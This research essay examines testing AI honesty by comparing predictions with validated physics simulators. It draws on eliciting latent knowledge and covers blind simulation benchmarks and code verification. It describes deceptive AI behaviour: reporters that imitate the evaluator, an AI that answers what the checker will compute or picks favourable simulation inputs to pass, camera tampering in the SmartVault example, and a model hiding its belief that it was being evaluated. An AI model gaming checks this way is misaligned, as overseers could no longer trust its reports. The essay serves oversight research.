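# Using validated simulators to test the honesty of AI predictions

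## Honesty, truth and the idea of checking an AI against a simulator

An AI system is honest when its answers report what it believes. People can hardly check this when the system knows more than they do, because they can't tell a sincere answer from a convenient one. For questions about the physical world, this problem may be partly solved by simulators, which are programs that compute the behaviour of a physical system from equations, starting conditions and parameters. Engineers and scientists have long used simulators and have compared some of them closely with experiments. When an AI predicts how hot a battery will get or how far a beam will sag, one of these tested simulators can compute the same quantity, and a mismatch gives the questioner a reason to look further.

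Comparing an AI's prediction with a simulator's output gives direct evidence about whether the prediction is true. Inferring from this whether the prediction is honest takes several steps, any of which can go wrong.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The underlying problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), is how to train an AI to report what it knows about events that its overseers cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on keeping advanced AI under human control.

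"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the toy example of the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a large array of sensors and actuators. No person can operate all the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI does it. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record next. A second network learns to imitate people's ratings of such footage. The AI searches many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video gets a high rating.

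The video can show a diamond even when the real one is gone, because some plans would swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would still predict the video correctly, but to do so, its internal computation has to represent the swap or tampering somehow, because that is what produces the video. The AI therefore contains information that the people watching the video lack. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues regard this as unstable, because people would have to keep adding sensors as the AI searched for plans to get around them.

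Developers would rather ask the AI, so they attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is an extra output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on scenes that people can label with confidence, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope it will still answer truthfully about scenes that nobody can understand.

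Two quite different reporters would get the same score in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by supposing that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows that show which depends on which. The first reporter, the direct translator, converts the values that the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. For example, if the predictor keeps track of what occupies each point in space, the direct translator locates the diamond and reports "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The second, the human simulator, ignores those values and answers with what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video.

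People judge the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss, the error score that training reduces. But when a plan is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports the theft while the human simulator reports that all is well. Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator. The same problem can arise when the grader is a computer program, since an AI can learn to imitate any fallible source of marks. Because "simulator" also means a physics program, "evaluator imitator" is a less confusing name for an AI that gives the answers its grader would give.

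### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A fact is latent for someone who cannot observe it directly, and in ELK that person is the questioner. Neptune's position was latent for the astronomers who inferred it from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846. An AI may have an instrument that its questioner lacks, or it may draw better conclusions from the same data. For example, a drone's operator can receive every laser range reading that the drone's AI receives and still be unable to interpret them.

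Their main example is a weather reporter, an AI that reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can mark its answers about these measurements because they have the same reports. They have no measurement of sunshine, so sunshine is latent for them and the training reward cannot depend directly on it. The AI can still make an informed guess about sunshine, since sunshine affects the measurements. The developers want the AI to report that guess.

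Two definitions follow. Let *Y* be the fact in question and *y* the AI's answer. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*, whatever the AI believes. It is honest if *y* is the value that the AI itself holds most probable, that is, if for every possible value *ŷ*

$$P_A(y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_A(\hat{y} \mid o).$$

Here $P_A$ is the probability of a value of *Y* under the AI's own, possibly wrong, picture of how the world works, and $o$ is everything the AI observes when it answers. Suppose the weather station's wind gauge jams and every report now reads "no wind". If the AI has learned of the fault and thinks a breeze is most likely, the honest answer is "a breeze", and "no wind" would be dishonest even if the day happened to be calm.

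An AI can always be honest in this sense, but it often cannot be truthful. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When the linesmen make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. A second referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that they have been bribed, and so overrules a correct report. That call is also honest but false, this time because of the referee's own beliefs. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, if the AI's observations are enough to single out the right value and the AI is capable enough to use them, its best guesses are correct, so the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

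That result is the main support for using truth as a test of honesty, but its two conditions are hard to meet. It also assumes that the AI and the questioner represent the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for very advanced systems.

### Why test truth, if honesty is the aim

The honesty formula uses the AI's own probabilities, which nobody can look up directly. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that telling strategic deception from simpler behaviour requires claims about an AI's internal beliefs and goals, which are difficult to establish at best and may be indeterminate for current language models. The AI's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide to what it believes. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2, a system from the AI company Anthropic, is much better than its predecessors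 at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Researchers do have some access to what goes on inside an AI. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of networks to turn an AI's internal activity into text and then rebuild the activity from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases in which the AI believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. This is direct evidence of an unstated belief, which no comparison with the outside world could have supplied. But a belief about being tested is very different from a numerical expectation about a piece of metal. Lie-detection methods are also hard to assess, because doing so requires AIs that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving show in *Did you lie?* that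 many of the AIs trained for this purpose do not.

Some physical claims, by contrast, are open to test without any theory of the AI's mind. Somebody can load the part and measure it. Truth also has a useful property as a target for reward. Friedl and colleagues imagine that an infallible video review checks every one of a referee's calls after the match and that the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is then to make the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest call, even on the occasions when it turns out to be false. Checking truth gives an incentive for honesty without anyone having to observe a belief, at least for as long as the checking lasts and makes no mistakes that the AI could learn to predict. (The same paper contains a proof that even faultless marking in training does not guarantee an honest AI afterwards.)

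Christiano and colleagues also saw the appeal of labels that record what really happened in scenes where a human observer would be fooled, because training on them would favour the direct translator over the human simulator. They consider several ways of getting better labels, such as having the person who planned the tampering write them, or using AI assistants to speed up human science until people understand much more. For each, they find a reporter that imitates the improved labeller and still fails on anything outside the labeller's understanding. Finally, they worry that human science could need too much computation to keep up with an AI's knowledge, since training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain the folding.

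The same objection applies to a physics simulator. It contains only the physics that people have understood and written down, and an AI might exploit an effect that is missing from it. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method with no conceivable counterexample, and a simulator does not meet that standard. But a check that works for ordinary questions in well-studied areas of engineering would still be worth having.

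Confusing honesty with accuracy is a practical danger. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) argues that developers often treat truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, when most of them measure accuracy. More capable AIs then look more honest simply because they get more facts right. A simulator check would encourage the same misreading, and probably more of it, because its numerical results look precise.

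### From a prediction to a judgement about honesty

Proof assistants such as Lean mechanically check each step of a formal proof, so an AI can try wild ideas in mathematics and its errors will still be caught. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) contrasts this with physics analyses, where correctness is a matter of probability, depends on the field, and often becomes clear only in hindsight. A simulator is the closest thing physics has to an automatic checker for predictions, but it is much weaker than a proof assistant because it needs checking too.

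Checking a simulator involves verification and validation. Verification establishes that the program solves its own equations correctly. Validation measures how well its results match experiments, for a stated use. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) notes that a "wrong trajectory renders as beautifully as a right one," so neither can be judged by how the output looks on screen.

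In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes one advantage simulators have over an AI as a source of predictions. The laws of physics have no preferences about how things turn out, so a very good simulator of them would be trustworthy in a way that a system with its own aims might not be. A simulator can still be wrong, however, and people choose its inputs.

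A small engineering problem shows what a check would involve. A steel bracket has a flat arm 200 mm long, 30 mm wide and 10 mm thick. One end is bolted to a wall, and a load of 300 newtons, roughly the weight of a 30 kg object, hangs from the other. An engineer asks an AI how far the free end will drop, and the AI answers 1.2 mm.

1. The engineer turns the answer into a claim about a quantity of interest, the one measurable number or event at stake. In this case it is the vertical movement of the free end under the stated load.
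2. The engineer sets up a reference simulator, the program that will serve as the standard, with the same shape, material, fixing and load.
3. The two numbers go side by side, each with its uncertainty.
4. The engineer reaches a verdict on whether the AI's claim is true. This needs evidence on how closely the simulator has matched real brackets of this sort.
5. From that verdict, and from whatever else is known about the AI, the engineer infers something about its honesty.

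For an arm this simple, a textbook formula can replace the simulator. The deflection is *FL*³/(3*EI*), where *F* is the load, *L* is the length, *E* is the stiffness of the material (about 200,000 newtons per square millimetre for steel) and *I* is the width times the cube of the thickness, divided by 12. The result is 1.6 mm, a third more than the AI's figure.

This evidence is not enough to conclude that the AI lied. If the engineer had entered a thickness of 11 mm, the formula would have given 1.2 mm, so a measurement error with the callipers could explain the whole difference. The formula also treats the wall and bolts as perfectly rigid, which they are not. The AI may have made an honest mistake. Or it may have thought 1.6 mm most likely and said 1.2 mm anyway. Of these explanations, only the last involves dishonesty.

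Agreement can also mislead. Suppose the AI thinks 1.2 mm is most likely but answers 1.6 mm because it expects the engineer's program to give that figure. If the arm drops by 1.6 mm, the answer is true but dishonest, and it still passes the check.

An honest answer may still leave out a lot. Friedl and colleagues define honesty for a single best guess among distinct values, so a continuous quantity such as a deflection first needs rounding, say to the nearest tenth of a millimetre. An AI that gives 1.2 mm a probability of 40% and 1.6 mm a probability of 35% is honest by this definition if it answers only "1.2 mm", though the other 60% may matter more to an engineer. A question about the expected value or the whole range would need a different definition of honesty.

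### What researchers have published

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that uses a validated simulator specifically to test an AI's honesty, or a proposal that works out such a test. Researchers have built many of the parts for other purposes.

*SimulRAG* (Xu, Chinazzi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this idea. Its system checks long answers about climate, influenza and city traffic, written by language models that are now old (mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It collects several answers to a question without consulting a simulator, splits them into single factual claims, and scores each claim by how well the collected answers support it. A language model with the simulator's handbook judges whether the simulator could test each claim. The system then runs the simulator on claims that are testable and poorly supported. If the output supports a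 claim, the claim stands. If the output contradicts it, the system rewrites it, and if the output is inconclusive, the claim keeps its old score. The share of true claims was 16.3% higher than with the best competing method.

The handbook test removed 34.5% of the claims about climate, 41% of those about influenza and 50.4% of those about traffic. Human reviewers confirmed that the simulators could not have checked most of the removed claims. Xu and colleagues had written the questions around what the simulators compute, so the proportion would presumably be higher with questions from ordinary users.

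The system does not measure honesty. Its reference answers come from simulator output, so a "true" claim is mostly one that agrees with the simulator. The climate and influenza programs are emulators, which are fast approximations of larger simulators, so their answers are a further step removed from any measurement. The system also overwrites claims that the simulator contradicts, whereas testing honesty would require keeping them and investigating why the AI made them. Only poorly supported claims go to the simulator, so an AI that told the same convenient falsehood in every answer would tend to escape the check.

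Other projects use simulators for related purposes. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (2026) describes a system that generates mechanics questions and takes the answers from a simulator. Across different AIs, accuracy on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with accuracy on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. That is decent evidence that a simulator can serve as an answer key for comparing AIs in elementary mechanics, but the paper measures accuracy, not honesty. *Simulate, Reason, Decide* (2026) tests an AI's explanation, which must match the simulator's mechanisms and outputs. An explanation can match both perfectly without being what the AI believes. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether language models notice that a simulator's errors affect the decision at hand. It gives them evidence from a deliberately altered simulator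 of a computer system without telling them what has changed.

Work on ELK itself has mostly focused on the AI's internals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers a contest in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals and led to 32 prizes. The winning families of ideas include penalties for reporters that depend on too many parts of the predictor and rewards for reporters whose answers are useful to another AI. None of them involves checking against an outside simulator. A forum post, *Can ELK be brute forced* (2026), suggests replacing the trained reporter with a formal proof of how the predictor's physics reduces to human physics. This would translate between two theories without testing particular predictions.

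One earlier benchmark pairs hidden facts with a computed truth. In the simplest tasks of *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), a vault is a short Python program and a diamond is an object in a list. Each task runs code for a robber and a protector, then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. A few characters of code are enough to make the vault print "Diamond" after the diamond is gone, but anyone can tell a real positive from a fake one by looking in the list. The program needs no validation because it doesn't represent a vault that exists elsewhere. A real bracket has no such list, so the check depends on how closely the simulator's arm resembles the steel one.

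## Turning a claim into a simulation

A simulator requires numerical inputs, but an AI's prediction is usually a sentence that specifies few of them. Whoever sets up the run has to choose the rest, and those choices can change the result by more than the error the check is meant to catch. A mismatch between the prediction and the simulation may therefore come from the chosen inputs rather than from the AI.

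### From a sentence to an input file

Suppose a workshop makes the steel bracket with an arm 5 mm thick instead of 10 mm. The arm is still 200 mm long and 30 mm wide, and the 300-newton load still hangs from its free end. An AI says, "this bracket will bend less than 13 mm under the load". The textbook formula gives 12.8 mm, so the claim looks true, but only by 0.2 mm.

The engineer has to make several decisions before the simulation can produce the 12.8 mm figure. The first is to define "bend" as the vertical movement of the free end from its position before loading. The engineer then takes the geometry from a drawing or from calliper measurements, which may disagree, and specifies the material's stiffness, and also its strength if the load is heavy. Boundary conditions describe what happens at the edges of the simulated object, such as how firmly the wall grips the arm and where the load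 acts. Starting conditions include whether the arm is at rest and whether earlier use has already bent it. The time span matters little for steel at room temperature, but a plastic bracket would go on sagging for months. Finally, the engineer sets a tolerance, which is how close to 13 mm the result may come before the check counts as undecided.

The sentence settles almost none of this. The table below changes one choice at a time and recalculates the drop with standard beam formulas.

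| Change to the set-up | Drop of the free end |
|---|---|
| None | 12.8 mm |
| Arm 4.9 mm thick | 13.6 mm |
| Arm tilts by 0.001 radian (0.06°) at the wall under load | 13.0 mm |
| Load hangs 10 mm short of the free end | 11.8 mm |
| Load spread evenly along the arm | 4.8 mm |
| Load released suddenly instead of lowered gently | briefly, up to 25.6 mm |
| Aluminium instead of steel | 36.6 mm |

A worse problem is that the formula ignores permanent deformation. The load produces a stress of about 480 newtons per square millimetre where the arm meets the wall, and common structural steel starts to deform permanently at about 250. An arm of that steel would bend well past 13 mm, while one of high-strength steel would spring back when the load was removed. The two steels have almost the same stiffness, so a simulator that treats steel as perfectly elastic returns 12.8 mm for both.

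Some claims are about an event instead of a number, for example that a ball will bounce off a wall before it lands. The simulator outputs a long list of positions and speeds, so somebody has to define what counts as a bounce. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, automate this step. In their system, a language model writes small programs that each scan the output for one kind of event and mark when it occurs. The system can also turn a goal stated in plain language into a program that scores a run. People can read these programs, which is an advantage when using them to check a claim. But the system selects them mainly by whether similar runs get similar marks, and doesn't compare the marks with events that people have labelled. Anyone using one of these programs to judge an AI would first need to try it on runs where the answer is obvious.

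### The NREL blind comparison

Engineers have some hard evidence on how much the set-up matters. In 2000 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, tested a wind turbine 10 metres in diameter in a NASA wind tunnel built for full-size aircraft, then invited specialists to predict the turbine's behaviour without seeing the measurements. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) reports the results.

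Thirty experts from 18 organisations took part, using 19 simulation tools. They worked on 20 cases, which varied the wind speed, the angle of the wind and whether the rotor sat upwind or downwind of the tower. Everyone received the same detailed description of the turbine. The measurements were very good, as the wind speed stayed within 0.25% of its nominal value and data sets taken weeks apart were virtually identical.

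The easiest cases had a steady wind blowing straight at the rotor, slow enough for the air to flow smoothly over the blades. Even in these cases, predicted power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value, and the predicted force bending the blades ranged from 85% to 150%. At higher wind speeds the blades stall, which means the air separates from their surface, and predicted power ranged from 30% to 275% of the measured value. If the expert who predicted 25% in the easy cases had used that result to check an AI's answer, a correct answer would have looked four times too high.

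The spread reflects the experts' choices as well as their programs. The turbine description included many wind-tunnel tests of the blade's cross-section, and each expert decided which to use or how to combine them. Those tests measured flow in two dimensions, so many experts also had to adjust the figures for a rotating blade with a tip. NREL deliberately left these decisions open because people who simulate turbines make them all the time. The participants suspected that such decisions explained most of the disagreement in the easy cases.

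We don't know how much of the spread came from people and how much from programs. Three of the teams used the same aerodynamics package, AeroDyn, so comparing their inputs might have helped to separate the two. But NREL published the results without the participants' names, to spare them embarrassment.

Simms and colleagues also noticed that some predictions were right by luck. An expert could overestimate the force on the inner part of the blade, underestimate it on the outer part, and still get the total power right. That simulation would have passed a check on power alone. The most accurate program, a full three-dimensional simulation of the airflow, closely matched the measured forces even in deep stall. But it took days to compute a single case and could handle only the simplest ones. Its user had also gotten poor results with some other blade shapes.

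### Later blind comparisons

Simulators have improved a great deal since then, but it is harder to say whether the spread has narrowed, because later comparisons come from other fields and measure different things.

Flemisch, Nordbotten and colleagues (2023), in *The FluidFlower International Benchmark Study*, asked nine research groups to forecast an experiment in which carbon dioxide was injected into a laboratory rig filled with layers of sand. Most groups predicted a very similar shape for the main gas plume after 24 hours. Two reported almost no gas anywhere in the rig by then, in one case because of the formula the group chose for capillary pressure, the difference in pressure between the gas and the water in the pores of the sand. The groups had to work out the position of the sand layers from photographs, and the rig volumes they simulated ranged from about 82 to 92 litres.

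A larger exercise on underground carbon storage tried to remove this kind of variation. Its organisers had four likely participants test a draft of the problem description, then held workshops to clear up ambiguities and reduce reporting mistakes. Of the 45 groups that signed up, 18 submitted valid results. Nordbotten, Fernø and colleagues (2025) still concluded in *Benchmarking CO2 Storage Simulations* that unreported human choices affected the results at least as much as the computational choices the groups reported. The exercise compared simulations only with each other, so it can't show which group was closest to the truth.

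*Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024) reports a better result. One team predicted the force needed to break a test piece and the path of the crack before the organisers released the data, and both predictions agreed well with the experiments. This is the team's account of its own entry, so it shows how good a blind prediction can be but is weak evidence of how good one usually is. Taken together, these studies suggest that even with better software, some of the spread in results still comes from the people running it, at least for complicated flows. A bracket should be much easier to predict, provided that somebody has measured it.

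### Language models as builders of simulations

Language models can now do much of the setup. A user describes a problem in plain words, and the system writes the input file, runs the simulator, reads any error messages and tries again. Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, tested general-purpose coding agents on this work. On FoamBench, part of the *CFDLLMBench* (2025) suite for fluid dynamics, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, solved 106 of 110 cases (96.4%). A case counted as solved only if the velocities and pressures matched those of a reference run. On FEABench, where the answer is a single number that must be within 10% of the correct value, the best agents solved only 5 of 15 cases. Newer systems have since overtaken these agents and would probably do better on these tests.

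The FoamBench score somewhat overstates what agents can do, because the cases are adapted from the simulator's official tutorials and the agent had to read the relevant tutorial before starting. Without tutorials, it solved 80.9% of the cases. Most other benchmarks check only that the code runs, which is a much weaker test. On FoamBench, Shi and Zhang found gaps of about 20 percentage points between scores for running and scores for matching the reference numbers.

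A simulation can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) gives the example of a valid material assigned to the wrong region. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes happen in the simulator MOOSE. Because MOOSE input files name each term of the equations, the researchers could write a program that reconstructs the equations from a file and compares them with the intended ones.

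They tried three language models on 220 problems, each worded fully enough to determine the right equations. When the only feedback came from running the file, 39–40% of all cases ran but departed substantially from the intended physics. Feedback from the equation comparison reduced this to 28–31%. But during these repairs, the program compared each file with equations the language model itself had extracted from the request, so it could not correct a misreading made during extraction.

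Vague requests also cause trouble. In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) asked a language model to simulate a cube under compression without specifying its size or material. The model immediately wrote a complete program for a 10 mm steel cube. With a checklist of what a problem must specify, the system instead asked about the size, the material, the load and how the bottom face was held.

The full system then attempted six standard engineering problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs came within 10% of the published answer. A second AI acted as a supervising engineer, without access to those answers. All 27 of its corrections were about what the problem meant, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. In one of the two failed runs, the system gave a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, and the supervising AI missed the error.

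Even a careful record of a simulation's assumptions can omit some choices. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, had an AI build a simulation of an oil reservoir and then describe it in three texts: detailed instructions, a technical report and a short journal-style summary. Three new agents each rebuilt the simulation from a different text. All three versions ran, but the agent with the technical report treated the fluids as incompressible, while the original had let them compress, and this made the water move quite differently. The first AI had not listed compressibility among its assumptions because it never made a decision about it, and had simply used a function that included it by default. The agent with the short summary also moved some of the wells and changed the shape of the rock layers.

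Several systems try to expose such gaps before anything runs. *DED-Agent* (2026), which simulates metal 3D printing, fills in missing values from documented defaults, flags them as assumptions, and asks the user when no default is safe. *ChronoAgentic* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns a request into a written plan for the user to approve, and doesn't write the program until every essential choice is settled. It met the benchmark's criteria in 82.5% of 80 scenes. Those criteria cover whether the right things happen in a physically believable way, which is a much looser standard than predicting a deflection to a tenth of a millimetre.

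### Keeping the builder independent

Turning a claim into a simulation leaves many choices open, and the AI under test should not make them. An AI that had predicted "less than 13 mm" and wanted to pass could place the load 10 mm short of the free end and get 11.8 mm. If nobody had specified the exact position, none of the numbers it entered would be false. An AI with no wish to deceive could also pass by misreading the question. If it thinks the load is spread along the arm, it will predict 4.8 mm and then build a simulation that gives 4.8 mm, because it makes the same mistake both times.

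Asking the AI to explain its set-up is a poor safeguard. Chiang and He (2026), in *False Summit and Silent Drift*, describe a researcher new to the field who used AI assistants to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon. One assistant used sophisticated physical arguments to defend wrong results through three revisions. Another error, an inlet speed about four times too high, went unnoticed for 13 further prompts. This is a single case study, but its remedy applies widely. The researcher set numerical criteria for success before each stage and did not accept the assistants' explanations as evidence.

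FluidFlower offers a template for keeping forecasts independent. For three months, the forecasting groups could not communicate with each other or with the people running the experiment. They could send questions to a coordinator at another university, who could pass them on anonymously. Each group stored its forecast where the others could not see it. The groups then had three months to discuss and revise their work, and they recorded their final forecasts before anyone compared them with the experiment.

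A check on an AI could work in mostly the same way. A coordinator would remove the answer from the claim, so that the builder receives the question "How far does the free end drop?" without the answer "13 mm". A builder who knew the answer might stop looking for mistakes as soon as the result seemed to fit. The builder would then record every input, including the simulator's defaults, before learning what the AI had said.

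The AI needs the same physical facts as the builder, since it can't be blamed for not knowing the arm's thickness. But it should not see the input file before answering, because an evaluator imitator could use the file to predict the simulator's output. If the AI's wording is ambiguous, the coordinator can ask what it meant, but only before the run.

Repeating the work with different teams shows how precisely the question has been defined. If three builders get 11.8, 12.8 and 13.6 mm, the sensible response is to find out why they differ and measure the bracket again. Averaging can help when measuring again is impossible, and in the NREL comparison the measured values were often near the average of the predictions. But teams can share an error. Most of the experts in that comparison overestimated blade bending at low wind speeds, and teams that all use the same wrong drawing or false sensor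 reading will share its error.

A question about a bracket doesn't justify nine research groups and several months of work. Language models make rebuilding a simulation several times far less work, and Lie and colleagues suggest using the differences between independently rebuilt simulations to find what a description leaves unspecified. For testing an AI, the models that build the simulations should preferably come from different developers, with a person reviewing the inputs. Several copies of the AI under test would probably make the same assumptions, so their agreement would add very little evidence.

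## How a simulator is verified and validated

Even a carefully built input file gives a wrong answer if the program solves its equations badly or if the equations leave out something important. Engineers check for these faults separately. Verification checks whether the program solves its equations correctly. This is purely mathematical, so it requires a computer but no experiments. Validation checks whether the equations represent the real system well enough, and Roache (2008) says in *Validation* that this requires experimental data, however good the program is.

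Verification has to come before validation. Clementi and Barba (2020), in *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics*, list this among the principles of the first guide on the subject from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). If engineers skip verification, a programming mistake that makes the simulated arm too flexible can hide the error of treating the wall and bolts as rigid. The simulator would then match the experiment for the wrong reasons.

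### Testing the program against an invented solution

Most simulators divide an object into small cells, replace the exact equations with approximate ones for each cell, and solve those. For solid parts, the usual method is finite element analysis. One way to test the program is to run it on a problem with a known exact answer, such as the bending of a straight beam. But such problems are few and simple, and they test only a small part of a large program.

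The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by working backwards. The programmer picks an answer and then works out which problem it is the answer to. For a straight arm, the equation of bending is

$$EI\,\frac{d^4w}{dx^4} = q(x),$$

where *w* is how far the arm has moved at distance *x* along it, *q* is the load per unit of length, and *EI* is the stiffness of the material times the shape factor from the textbook formula. Suppose the programmer chooses the curve *w* = *A* sin(π*x*/*L*). Differentiating it four times gives the load that would produce it:

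$$q(x) = EI\,A\left(\frac{\pi}{L}\right)^4 \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi x}{L}\right).$$

The programmer enters this load, sets the conditions at the two ends to match the sine curve, and checks whether the program returns that curve. No real bracket would carry such a load, but that doesn't matter because the test checks only the mathematics.

The program only approximates the curve, because it works with cells. If the cells have size *h*, the error is roughly *Ch*ᵖ, where *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of accuracy. With a second-order method, halving the cell size divides the error by four. The programmer knows from theory what the order should be and checks it on successively finer grids. Suppose somebody typed 10 instead of 12 in the formula for *I*. The simulated arm would be 20% too stiff, and the programmer would notice the mistake because the arm's movement would stay about 17% too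 small however fine the grid.

*Implicit Time-Marching for Lagrange Multiplier Formulation for Couple Stress Elastodynamics* (2025) contains a typical small test. The researchers chose as the answer a wavy pattern of movement in a square that fades away at the edges. They derived the force that would produce it, ran the program and confirmed that the error fell steadily as they added cells. Requiring only a steady fall is fairly lenient, because a program with a mistake that slows the improvement would also pass.

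A stricter test compares the observed order of accuracy with the order predicted by theory. *A Jacobian-free Newton-Krylov method for high-order cell-centred finite volume solid mechanics* (2026) does this for three versions of a method on four types of grid. The stress errors shrank at the expected rates in all three versions. In one version, though, the displacement error shrank at third order at first, then at second order on finer grids. Because this happened in both two and three dimensions, the paper attributes it to the method itself. An unexpected order is therefore a reason to investigate, but not always a sign of a programming mistake.

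According to *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, the technique can find any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. It can miss a mistake that makes the error larger without changing how fast the error shrinks. It also can't find mistakes in parts of the program that the invented problem doesn't use, so a test with perfectly elastic steel would not check the code for permanent bending.

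This kind of testing matters more now that language models write simulation programs as well as input files. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 language models 17 finite element programming tasks and compared the results with reference programs. The best model succeeded in 87.1% of attempts without running its code. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent that could run and revise its code, had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times.

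Hamdi and colleagues then examined 249 runs in which agents had submitted wrong programs despite their own checks. In 28.5% of these runs, the tests contained the same error as the program. In about 70%, the agents had relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong program can pass. When one agent wrote the program and another wrote the tests, the chance of three successes in a row rose to 88.8%. The researchers call this arrangement exploratory, but it fits the earlier advice to keep the builder of a simulation independent. Writing good tests seems to be a separate skill from writing programs. The language model that was best at writing programs scored 49.9% on the test-writing tasks, compared with 82.6% for the best tester.

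### Refining the grid

A program that passes these tests can solve its equations, but a particular run may still use cells too coarse for the object being simulated. Engineers estimate the resulting error by repeating the run on finer grids.

Take the 5 mm arm from the earlier example, made of high-strength steel so that it springs back, and reduce the load to 234 newtons. The textbook formula gives a drop of 10.0 mm, but suppose that the engineer doesn't know this. The engineer runs the simulator on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, and gets 9.20, 9.80 and 9.95 mm. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, sets out the standard calculation. Call the finest result *f*₁, the middle one *f*₂ and the coarsest *f*₃, and let *r* = 2 be the ratio between neighbouring cell sizes. The order of accuracy is

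$$p = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{f_2 - f_3}{f_1 - f_2}\right)}{\ln r} = \frac{\ln(0.60/0.15)}{\ln 2} = 2.$$

Put simply, the second refinement changed the answer by a quarter as much as the first. If this pattern continues, the next refinement will add about 0.04 mm and the one after it about 0.01 mm. All the remaining changes add up to 0.05 mm, so the engineer can estimate the result for infinitely small cells, a step called Richardson extrapolation:

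$$f_0 = f_1 + \frac{f_1 - f_2}{r^p - 1} = 9.95 + \frac{0.15}{3} = 10.00 \text{ mm}.$$

This agrees with the textbook formula. For most real parts no such formula exists, so the engineer also needs an error band. Roache proposed the grid convergence index for this purpose:

$$\text{GCI} = 1.25 \times \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{f_1\,(r^p - 1)} = 1.25 \times \frac{0.15}{9.95 \times 3} \approx 0.63\%.$$

That is about 0.06 mm either side of the finest result. The factor of 1.25 is a safety margin, which rises to 3 if the engineer has only two grids and must assume the order instead of calculating it. Roache explains that the margin is based on experience with many calculations, and that the resulting band contains the exact solution of the equations about 95% of the time.

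The NPARC tutorial ends with a check on whether the grids are fine enough for the pattern to hold. The engineer also calculates the index for the two coarser grids, divides it by *r*ᵖ times the index for the two finer ones, and looks for a result near 1. For the bracket it is 1.015. This check is much weaker than it looks if the order comes from the same three results, because the ratio then always equals *f*₁/*f*₂, in this case 9.95/9.80. It is close to 1 whenever the two finest results are close to each other, whether or not the pattern holds. Two better signs are an observed order that matches the theory and a fourth grid that gives the predicted 9.99 mm.

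Real problems are seldom as tidy as the bracket. The tutorial's own example calculates the share of the air's pressure that remains after it passes through a supersonic intake. The observed order is 1.79, where theory predicts 2, and the likely reasons include shock waves, turbulence and stretched grid cells. The index is only 0.1%, but it describes the distance from the exact solution of the equations, which may differ from what a real intake does.

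A grid study also can't detect most programming mistakes. If a programmer typed 10 instead of 12, the three grids would give 7.67, 8.17 and 8.29 mm. The order would still be 2 and the index 0.63%, but the results would converge on the wrong value, 8.33 mm. For this reason Roache calls a grid study meaningless unless someone has verified the code first.

### Comparing the simulator with an experiment

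The engineer now builds the bracket, hangs the load on it and measures a drop of 10.40 mm. The simulator's result was 9.95 mm. Some of the 0.45 mm difference may come from the gauge, or from a slightly wrong thickness in the input file, rather than from the simulator.

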